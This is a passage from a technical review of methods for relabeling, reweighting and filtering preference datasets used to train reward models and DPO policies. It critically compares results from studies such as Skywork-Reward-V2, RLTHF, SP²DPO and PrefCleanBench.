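Afzali and colleagues show some of the pairs on which the annotator and the workers disagree. In one, both responses read "You're welcome", and the annotator's confidence is 0.03. Relabeling does no harm there, and giving the pair almost no weight seems right. In another, from a conversation about avoiding taxes, the annotator ranks "You can download it from your browser" above a response that names the website with a confidence of 0.9999, and it's hard to see what mistake in the workers' label this corrects.

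Using C as a weight, with no cutoff, gave 69.9% for the OPT pair and 75.2% for the Qwen pair, better than keeping the top 30%. It also saves the developer from choosing a cutoff, which matters because the best one varied between datasets. However, the annotator was useful only for responses like those in the corpus. When Afzali and colleagues had it judge new responses that the policy generated during training, the results were much worse than with a dedicated reward model.

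### Relabeling to keep the annotator constant

Some researchers relabel a corpus without expecting better labels. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how much a policy learns from its own responses with how much it learns from the ready-made responses in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 labeled the UltraFeedback responses, but the new responses needed labels from somewhere else. If the policy had done better on one set, the reason could have been the responses or the annotator's preferences.

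They therefore discarded GPT-4's labels and used PairRM, a model that ranks responses by comparing them in pairs, to label both sets. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares each response with a reference response. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Policy | Before training | UltraFeedback responses | Policy's own responses |
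|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's as from its own. PairRM labeled both sets, so a change of annotator can't explain the difference between the models. PairRM may still be more accurate on one kind of response than on the other.

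Llama-3's 3.1-point gain from the relabeled UltraFeedback is the whole effect of preference training, so it doesn't show how much relabeling contributed. To measure that, Sun and colleagues would also have had to train on the same responses with GPT-4's original labels. The same limitation applies to any study that relabels a corpus before training and reports only how much the trained model improved on its starting point.

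### From a verdict to a strength

A chosen-or-rejected label is the same whether the rejected response contains a dangerous error or a slightly clumsy sentence. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had language models grade the pairs in UltraFeedback and, without flipping any labels, used the grades to set how strongly each pair influences DPO.

Three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) each judged 59,960 pairs under three prompts, so every pair received nine verdicts. In each verdict, the model names the main difference between the responses, such as safety, factuality or style. It also gives two scores from 0 to 1, m for the size of the difference and c for its confidence that the difference is real and the existing label is justified. The prompts tell the judge not to count length as a merit and to give low confidence when the label is debatable or may be wrong.

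He and colleagues multiply m by c, take the median over a model's three prompts, and convert the result g into a value of β, the DPO setting that otherwise stays the same for all pairs:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × g

They then average β over the three models. The calculation doesn't use the category. β is 0.22 for a large difference that the judges are sure about (m = 0.8, c = 0.9) and 0.06 for a small one that they are unsure about (m = 0.2, c = 0.5).

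A low β isn't simply a low weight. Let z be how much further training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The pair then pulls on z with a strength of

β · σ(−βz)

At the start of training, z is 0, and a pair with a β of 0.3 pulls ten times as hard as one with a β of 0.03. A low β continues to limit the pull of a wrong label even if the rest of the corpus teaches the policy the opposite, because the pull never exceeds β, however negative z becomes. But if the label is right and merely trivial, z grows, and the low-β pair eventually pulls harder. By z = 20, it pulls about fourteen times as hard as the high-β pair, whose loss is already close to zero. Grading a style difference as minor may therefore slow the policy's response to it at first but move the policy further in the end.

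He and colleagues trained four policies and compared them with ordinary DPO, for which they tried three values of β and kept the best. They also tried a random β for each pair. The scores are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy | Untrained | Random β per pair | DPO, best single β | β from all nine verdicts | Best graded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
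| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

With all nine verdicts, the graded method scored slightly below ordinary DPO on all three policies for which He and colleagues report it. The last column shows the best version for each policy, chosen by the same score they report and from a longer list than the three ordinary DPO runs, which favors the graded method. Even so, it gained only 1.07 and 0.10 points on two policies and lost 1.34 and 0.61 on the others. A different judge gave the best result in each of the first three rows, so a developer would not have known in advance which one to use.

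The nine-verdict version beat random values of β by between 0.8 and 2.2 points, so the grades seem to contain some useful information. Shuffling the graded values among the pairs would have been a cleaner test, because the random values could also have done worse by being too high or too low on average. Using about 540,000 verdicts improved results about as much as trying three values of β did.

### Which model should do the relabeling?

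*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges by measuring how often they agreed with existing labels on pairs from 17 public sources. The models had between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Eleven of the sources, including HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, have preference labels, which came from people in nine and from AI in two. The other six are benchmarks with reference answers.

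The judges matched the reference label on 66.5% of the pairs on average, so relabeling with a typical judge would change about one label in three. This is close to the rate for Afzali and colleagues' tiny annotators on HH-RLHF. Larger judges agree with the labels more often, but the gain is limited. Cao and colleagues measured 63.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 70.8% for Qwen3.5-27B. When Afzali and colleagues increased the size of their Qwen annotator from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, its agreement with human labels rose from 62.5% to 65.7%.

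A judge that matched every existing label would correct nothing, so high agreement with those labels isn't necessarily good in a relabeling judge. A developer could instead choose the judge that scores best on a reward-model benchmark, where the labels are more trustworthy. But a high score there doesn't guarantee that training on the judge's labels will produce a good policy.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) built several new corpora from UltraFeedback's prompts and trained both a reward model and a policy on each. One corpus always labeled the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without using a judge. It produced the best policy, with an average gain of 0.137 over the starting model on four benchmarks, and the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100 on RewardBench 2. Random pairs labeled by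 a judge gave a gain of 0.046 for the policy and 0.278 for the reward model. The corpora contain different responses as well as different labels, so this isn't a direct comparison of judges. But it shows that data can be poor for training a reward model and still be very good for training a policy with DPO.

Melikidze and colleagues also repeated UltraFeedback's original recipe with responses from 30 newer open-weight models and their own judge, which scored the same four qualities as GPT-4 had. The average policy gain was 0.036, compared with 0.037 for the original pairs, and the reward-model gain was 0.287, compared with 0.295. Neither difference is meaningful by their estimate of random variation. Although the average policy gains were similar, the new corpus did better on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Because the responses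 and the judge both changed, better labels could have made up for less useful pairs, or more useful pairs for worse labels.

### Corrected errors or a different taste?

When a judge reverses a label, it may have caught a mistake or it may be applying different criteria. Cao and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by asking each judge separate questions about 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, as well as which response was better overall.

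After leaving out two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the responses, Cao and colleagues found that judges who picked opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The judges differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights from each judge's overall choices, and the weights were stable when they repeated the estimate on another part of the data. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Random errors would not produce such stable weights, so a good part of the disagreement between judges comes from consistent differences in how they weigh the attributes.

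In one HH-RLHF pair that Cao and colleagues examined, a user asks for the best home workout routine. One response says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer, and the other lists exercises. The original label favours the list, as did six of the seven people they asked. The 21 judges split 10 to 11, although all of them considered the list more specific. Whether relabeling keeps the original label therefore depends almost entirely on which judge the developer picks.

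Another pair fits both readings. A user asks how to care for themselves after a tooth extraction. The chosen response suggests flossing and keeping the mouth moist, and the rejected one says to ask a doctor or nurse. Thirteen of the 21 judges preferred the rejected response, while the people favoured the chosen one by four to two. The judges may be overruling a reasonable wish for a direct answer, or they may be right to distrust casual medical advice. The votes don't show which reading is correct, but a dentist's opinion of the advice might help.

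Correcting labels is easiest to justify when someone can check the answer. If two judges disagree about whether a final answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong, and a judge that is usually right will remove real errors. But among judges who picked opposite winners, agreement was weakest on these checkable questions, at 66% for the correctness of the final answer and 64% for factual accuracy, compared with 92% for harmfulness.

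Cao and colleagues also measured how much more often judges would agree with the labels if they weighted attributes differently. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each source's labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and it rose for all 21 judges. So about a sixth of the disagreement came from labels that follow a consistent rule the judge doesn't share. Relabeling would have overwritten that rule, whether it was good or bad. The rest of the disagreement could come from random slips, individual tastes, errors by the judge, or rules too complicated for a weighted sum.

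A developer who wants to keep the labelers' priorities can use a small set of labels to adjust the judge before relabeling. With 256 labels from each source, reweighting raised the agreement of the four judges tested by 1.7 to 4.1 points. A judge fitted to the old labels also learns their consistent mistakes, which a developer can avoid by using a few hundred new, carefully checked labels instead.

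## What does human checking add to model relabeling?

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had models judge most of a corpus of 40 million public preference pairs and people check part of it. They trained a family of reward models on the result, which Afzali and colleagues later used as their standard. In Liu and colleagues' tests, cleaning by model judges alone barely improved the data, and unaided human judgments did little better. The large gains came when people judged with the help of written criteria, a search engine and language models.

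### How the Skywork pipeline works

Liu and colleagues gathered pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or response written by a language model. Before anyone judges a pair, language models write a short description of it, noting the type of task, whether the preference is objective and how controversial it is. They also list the qualities the user would want in a response and write a guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 of these descriptions, they accepted the task type in 96% of cases and the objective-or-subjective label in 87%.

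The pipeline then runs for eight rounds, starting from a public set of 80,000 pairs. People produce "gold" labels and a group of language models produces "silver" labels. Each round has three steps.

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. Search the pool for pairs that resemble the gold pairs the reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
3. Label the new pairs. Before judging a pair, the models see up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model judges several times, and the combined vote becomes the silver label.

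In the second step, the number of similar pairs k depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the gold label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong adds eight similar pairs for labeling. A pair it gets right with 60% confidence adds four, and one it gets right with 95% confidence adds one. Most of the labeling therefore goes to the kinds of pairs the reward model judges poorly.

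The eight rounds cover about a million pairs. Liu and colleagues report that people verified fewer than 500,000, but their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months suggests roughly 80,000 to 120,000.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs go through automatic checks. The model judges relabel a pair only if the best reward model from the eight rounds disagrees with its label, again with similar gold pairs in the prompt. For a second check, Liu and colleagues train a gold reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They keep a label only if the gold reward model agrees with it, along with either the judges or the best reward model. The final corpus contains about 26 million pairs. One experimental model also trained on discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

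### Cleaning by models and by people

Liu and colleagues ran their controlled tests on the first round because repeating the whole pipeline with one part missing would have taken too long. They took a random sample of unverified pairs, cleaned it in several ways and added each version to the same starting data. They then compared the resulting reward models by their average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks.

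Filtering by model judges alone added 0.1 point, which could be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points. Giving the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points over plain model labels.

It isn't clear what each gain is measured against. The text gives the 2.3 points as a gain over the starting model, but the explanation of the chart describes its figures as changes from one bar to the next. Judges with gold examples achieve less than half of what people achieve if the text is right, but do slightly better than people if the chart is right. Human curation makes the largest difference on either reading.

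The filtered sets are also smaller than the unfiltered sample, and people and models may have removed different numbers of pairs. Some of the gain from human checking may therefore come from dropping pairs without a clear winner.

The 0.1-point gain may also depend on which models judged the pairs. Liu and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in the early rounds and brought in stronger ones with web search near the end. When the whole group voted directly on seven reward-model benchmarks, it averaged 86.0, about the same as the 85.8 of their 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The group did better than that reward model on the two benchmarks that test correctness, by 6.2 and 7.8 points. Newer judges might therefore improve a corpus by more than 0.1 point without human help, but Liu and colleagues could not afford to run their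 automatic cleaning at scale with the latest reasoning models.

### What the protocol changes for the annotator

A separate experiment compared three ways of organizing the human labeling. The same annotators labeled three different sets of pairs, so they could not reuse their earlier answers from memory. The sets had a similar mix of tasks, objective questions and controversial ones.

| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
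|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Written attributes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The choice of set could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from bare judgments, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way. About two thirds of the 3.2-point gain appeared only when annotators could use the full protocol.

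Under the protocol, annotators choose the response that better meets the criteria written for that prompt, not simply the one they like better, as they would given only the conversation and the responses. They must look up factual claims with a search engine, and they have a language model run any code to see if it works. They may consult language models on other points but may not simply adopt a model's verdict. If two responses give different dates for a treaty and the one with the wrong date is better written, an annotator in a hurry may well pick it, but one who has to look up the date probably won't.

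For many objective pairs, a language model also marks each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator reads it. So the gain credited to humans in this experiment comes from a person and several language models working together. It supports having a person check a model's verdict much more than it supports replacing the model with a person.

Human checking helps where model judges need it. When Cao and colleagues' judges picked opposite winners, they agreed least on factual accuracy and final answers, which a human checker can often settle with a search engine or a test run.

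The protocol also affects which pairs enter the corpus. Liu and colleagues prioritized objective pairs with little controversy, and annotators discarded a pair when they could not tell which response was better. In many of the doubtful pairs, the user asks something vague and both responses ask for clarification in slightly different words, like the two questions about running in HH-RLHF. Leaving these out makes sense, but it also makes the corpus resemble the benchmarks, where Liu and colleagues noticed that the better response is usually clear. They acknowledge that fixed criteria for each pair may miss minority preferences.

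Checking labels one pair at a time cannot find every fault. *RM-R1* (2025), a study of reward models that reason before they judge, found such a fault in the 80,000-pair set that the Skywork pipeline starts from. In all the pairs from one source, the rejected response contains a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and the chosen response does not. A reward model can learn to look for the marker and ignore the content. Relabeling would not help, because the labels may be right in all these pairs, so *RM-R1* dropped the whole source.

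### Agreement with the verified labels

Liu and colleagues also labeled their gold pairs again in four ways and compared the results with the verified human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

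People without tools did better than models alone on both objective and subjective pairs, especially the subjective ones. Combining models with human curation added six points on objective pairs but only one on subjective pairs, where a search engine is less useful. Retrieved examples helped about equally on both.

This comparison favours the full recipe because the verified labels come from annotators who also had written attributes, search engines and language models. If a model's mistake convinced an annotator, the verified label is wrong, so another model that makes the same mistake counts as correct and a person who judges the pair correctly without tools counts as wrong.

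The retrieved examples add to this advantage because they also come from the gold set. They show the models how the same team of fewer than 20 people judged similar pairs. This may teach the models what to check on objective questions, but on subjective ones it may only teach them the team's taste. That is useful to a developer who wants to reproduce that taste, but it doesn't make the labels more correct.

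A later test covers pairs that only the automatic stage had handled. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the gold reward model and the best reward model had kept, compared with 71% when two older Skywork reward models did the filtering. The human-verified data therefore made the automatic checks considerably better, but people would still have reversed about one in seven of the labels that passed.

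### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

Each round builds on the one before, so an advantage in the first round could grow or disappear later. Liu and colleagues cleaned the pairs collected in each round again using only a reward model and model judges, without the human-labeled examples.

| Training data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no cleaning | 70.5 | 72.2 |
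| Cleaning without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Cleaning with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |

The advantage of human guidance grew from 2.5 to 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues put the final gap at eight to nine points, but that figure includes the gain from flipping discarded pairs, which helped the guided version much more than the unguided one.

Even the version without human guidance depends partly on human work. It uses pairs that the main pipeline found by looking for disagreements with gold labels, and its filter appears to be the main pipeline's own reward model. A fully automatic pipeline would have had to find its own pairs and might have done worse. The guided version also had human-verified pairs in its training data, so the gap between the two versions combines the effects of those pairs and of better model labels.

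### From reward models to policies

To test the reward models in practice, Liu and colleagues trained two policies with reinforcement learning. The scores below are averages over two versions of Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench. All of these benchmarks use models to rate the responses.

| Reward model used for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, supervised tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
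| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New Skywork model, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New Skywork model, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reinforcement learning with the earlier 8B reward model made the Llama policy worse than supervised tuning alone. The new 8B model raised the policy's score by 7.7 points, to slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The Qwen policy improved with every reward model, including the earlier 8B model, but it improved more with the new one.

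These results show that the new reward models are better for training policies, but not how much of the improvement comes from cleaning, because the earlier models were trained on about 80,000 pairs and the new ones on 26 million. The additional pairs cover more kinds of prompts, which could help even if their labels were no better. The reinforcement learning prompts also came from the same pool as the new models' training data, so these models were scoring responses to kinds of prompts they had been trained on.

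A fairer test would train another reward model on an equally large sample of the pool with its original labels and use that model to train a policy. On reward-model benchmarks, adding more uncleaned pairs hardly helped, so volume alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The policy results don't include the same comparison.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Most corpora are too large for people to check every pair, so it matters which pairs they check. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a model judge matched the human label on 68% of about 155,000 pairs from a public chatbot-comparison site. People who checked a random tenth of such a corpus would find only about a tenth of the disagreements.

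*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose which pairs people check. GPT-4o first labels a set of pairs, and the reward model learns from those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by score gap. It keeps the label when the gap is large and positive, and flips it automatically when the gap is strongly negative. People start with the pairs whose gap is negative but not quite low enough for automatic flipping.

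The next reward model trains on the human-labeled pairs and on the pairs where the gap agrees with GPT-4o's label. Each human-labeled pair appears several times in the training data, so that the few corrections can influence the model despite the much larger number of GPT-4o labels. After a few rounds on a random quarter of the corpus, the final reward model labels the whole corpus.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy on test pairs rose from a GPT-4o baseline of 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Going by the ratios they report, the same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

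The human labels had little effect without the rest of the method. In a smaller experiment on HH-RLHF, the full method raised the reward model's score from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. The score reached 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% when human labels were included but not repeated and doubtful GPT-4o labels were kept. So a developer who corrects a few percent of a corpus and trains on it as usual may see almost no improvement.

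For the final test, Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' responses with the starting model's.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

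On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than the starting model, while selected human labels raised the win rate by almost nine points. The method also beat full human labeling on both corpora. Xu and colleagues credit this to leaving noisy pairs out of reward-model training. Relabeling the whole corpus with one reward model may also have evened out random errors in the human labels.

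However, the "human" labels in this experiment were the ones already in the two corpora, after a reward model had flipped 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. The flips made the labels more consistent and so easier for another reward model to reproduce, which may be why accuracy came so close to 90%. The experiment is good evidence that selected pairs are more useful than random ones, but much weaker evidence that 6% would be enough with real annotators, who would find the selected pairs harder than average and make more mistakes on them.

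### Asking several people about every pair

Repeated human judgments can improve labels without a model. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared the two responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2. They rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

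For each pair, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three votes closest to one another. They removed the 10% of pairs on which these three votes differed by more than two points. With votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, the closest three run from −1 to 3, so the pair would be removed. They also removed the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) rose from 0.49 to 0.88. It was bound to rise because the procedure removes the votes and pairs that lower agreement. Retraining is a better test of whether the remaining labels are more useful.

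| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Closest three votes, pairs with a wide spread removed | 93.7 |
| Closest three votes, pairs with a wide spread kept | 92.7 |
| All votes, pairs with a wide spread kept | 92.3 |

Removing the contested pairs gained 1.0 point, even though it shrank the corpus, and ignoring outlying votes gained another 0.4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose the learning rate and the saved version of each model by its RewardBench score, which makes it hard to tell a real gain this small from a lucky choice.

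The question annotators answer also seems to matter. The people who compared the responses had also rated each one separately on a five-point scale, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues derived a second set of preference labels from those ratings. They then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO on each set of labels. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on direct comparisons had a length-controlled win rate of 40.4%, and the one trained on converted ratings had 32.6%, compared with 38.1% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, direct comparisons gave a score of 52.8 and converted ratings gave 47.7, both below the starting model's 55.7.

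Ratings lose information when two responses get the same score. In 45.5% of those pairs, annotators still showed a consistent preference when they compared the responses directly. The set converted from ratings has no label for tied pairs, so the two training sets contain different pairs as well as different labels. Because annotators gave both kinds of judgment in the same task, the result applies to how to ask for judgments, not to correcting an old corpus later.

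### Re-ranking and expert judgments

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a much larger human effort on existing corpora. Its 150,000 manually labeled examples mostly use prompts from public sets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For these prompts, a newer language model added a third response to the two in the corpus, and annotators ranked all three. A reward model trained on these rankings learns from new responses as well as new judgments, so we can't tell how much of any improvement comes from replacing the old labels.

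Expert judgments are most useful when ordinary annotators can't tell which response is right. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) reports a check by two professional psychotherapists on PsyCoPref, a set of counselling responses with synthetic preference labels. The therapists agreed with the existing labels 88.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (87%). If one therapist relabeled the whole set, roughly one label in nine would change, and another therapist might disagree with many of those changes.

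Adding PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 and retraining improved reward models on counselling pairs and on RewardBench, but this measures the value of new pairs, not of expert corrections. Experts may have more to correct in technical subjects. Liu and colleagues found that non-specialists could not easily identify the better response to some prompts, but they used language models with tools because expert annotation was too expensive.

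## Should suspect comparisons be removed, flipped or given less weight?

Removing suspect pairs has usually given better policies than flipping their labels. The main exception is the Skywork pipeline, where adding discarded pairs with flipped labels improved the reward model on all seven benchmarks. Differences in how often each detector was right explain much of this conflict. Giving suspect pairs less weight works well on artificially flipped labels, but results on real corpora are mixed.

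### Thirteen methods on four corpora

PrefCleanBench, the benchmark by Yeh and Li, combines eight detectors with one or both treatments, which makes 13 methods.

| Detector | Pairs it flags | Treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | GPT-4o scores the rejected response higher | Remove, flip |
| Score gap | The average gap across eight reward models trained on the corpus is among the smallest | Remove, flip |
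| Unanimous vote | All six public reward models score the rejected response higher | Remove, flip |
| Majority vote | At least four of the six do | Remove, flip |
| Prompt complexity | The prompt has few topic tags | Remove |
| Prompt diversity | Other prompts already cover its tags | Remove |
| Difficulty | The prompt makes the chosen response too easy to predict, or doesn't help at all | Remove |
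| Difficulty gap | The chosen response is unusually easy compared with the rejected one | Remove, flip |

The six public reward models score between 90.4 and 95.1 on RewardBench, so they are stronger than the eight that Yeh, Wang and colleagues used a year earlier.

The last four detectors don't look for wrong labels. For complexity and diversity, a tagging model lists what each prompt is about, and Yeh and Li keep only 6,000 prompts. The difficulty score uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

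difficulty(x,y) = perplexity of y given x / perplexity of y alone

If a response has a perplexity of 10 on its own and 8 after its prompt, its difficulty score is 0.8. A score above 1 suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt. The difficulty gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

For each version of a corpus, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO, making one pass over the data each time. The table gives the average reward from a gold reward model that is not on the committee. Where a detector has two figures, the first is for removal and the second for flipping.

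| Detector | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Model judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Score gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Majority vote | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
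| Prompt complexity | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Prompt diversity | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| Difficulty | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Majority vote with removal gave the highest reward on every corpus. Five detectors have both a removal and a flipping variant, which makes 20 direct comparisons, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of them. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three, once by 0.005.

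GPT-4o also compared each policy's responses to 200 prompts with those of the policy trained on the original corpus. Majority vote with removal had win-tie rates of 65% to 77%. Flipping did better under GPT-4o's judgments than under the gold reward model's, and majority vote with flipping had a win-tie rate of 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

On that corpus, flipping the majority-vote pairs halved the reward, from 6.318 to 3.179. This is weaker evidence against flipping than it looks, because removing only the unanimous pairs gave almost the same score, 3.273. Removing all the majority-vote pairs, which include the unanimous ones, raised the reward to 8.478. Two other gold reward models also score these policies far apart, so the choice of scorer doesn't explain the difference. It's hard to see how label noise could cause it, and something may have gone wrong in training or in preparing the data. With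 the other three detectors, flipping lowered the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF by only 0.2 to 1.1 points.

### What removal takes out

To see why removal did better, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs usually had a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, and swapping the labels doesn't improve these pairs. Some of the flagged labels were already correct, so flipping made them wrong.

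Results from the two prompt-based methods suggest that removal can help even without identifying wrong labels. On HH-RLHF, filtering by prompt complexity kept 6,000 prompts out of about 160,000 training pairs without using the labels, and the reward rose from 6.001 to 6.720. Better prompts and the much shorter training run could each explain part of this gain. Majority vote with removal still did better than both prompt-based methods on all four corpora, so using the votes probably helps too.

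Yeh and Li argue that the committee did better than GPT-4o alone because it is more likely to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. In their account, a single judge has to pick one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee's votes are mixed. But their rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against its label. If the models voted at random, this would happen in 22 of 64 cases, or 34%, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The committee may instead have been better at recognizing the pairs that do have a right answer.

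### How much to remove

The score-gap method needs a cutoff. Yeh and Li tried four and put the best one for each corpus in their main results, judging sometimes by the win-tie rate and sometimes by the reward. This favours the method over the votes, which had no setting to tune. The average rewards for score-gap removal were:

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
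|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of comparisons, which they note is close to the estimated noise in HH-RLHF. The win-tie rates support this advice better than the rewards do. Only six of the 16 cleaned corpora in the table beat the original on reward, and on UltraFeedback the reward fell with every further cut. Cleaning by the difficulty gap beat the original on reward in nine of 16 cases, but the cutoff with the highest reward was 10% on three of the original corpora and 30% on the fourth.

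On HelpSteer2, removing 10% of the pairs lowered the score by 0.85 points, and removing the next 10% reversed the whole loss. Label quality is unlikely to change so abruptly, so much of the difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs. Majority vote's gain on the same corpus is smaller than this difference, at only 0.33 points.

### Other base models and training algorithms

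Repeating the experiment on other models gives a better idea of which gains are reliable. The table shows how much majority vote with removal changed the average reward for each base model.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
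| Phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

All five models improved clearly on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two corpora with many harmful prompts. On UltraFeedback the changes were tiny, and on HelpSteer2 only Llama-3-8B improved noticeably. Prompt complexity generalized worse, lowering the reward in nine of the 16 cases with the other four base models.

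Yeh and Li also tried seven other preference-training algorithms on Llama-3-8B. Majority vote with removal raised the reward in 26 of 28 cases. In the other two, the reward fell from 3.826 to 3.369 with KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 6.920 to 4.305 with CPO on HelpSteer2. With ORPO, the reward on UltraFeedback rose by 2.47 points, while no other algorithm gained more than 0.34 there. Results from single runs can evidently be far too high or too low, so the overall count is more trustworthy than any one figure.

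### What is a doubtful pair worth?

A short calculation shows when flipping should beat removal. Let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that a careful annotator picks the better response, where Δ is its lead in score. If random mistakes then reverse a share ε of the labels, the recorded label favours the better response with probability

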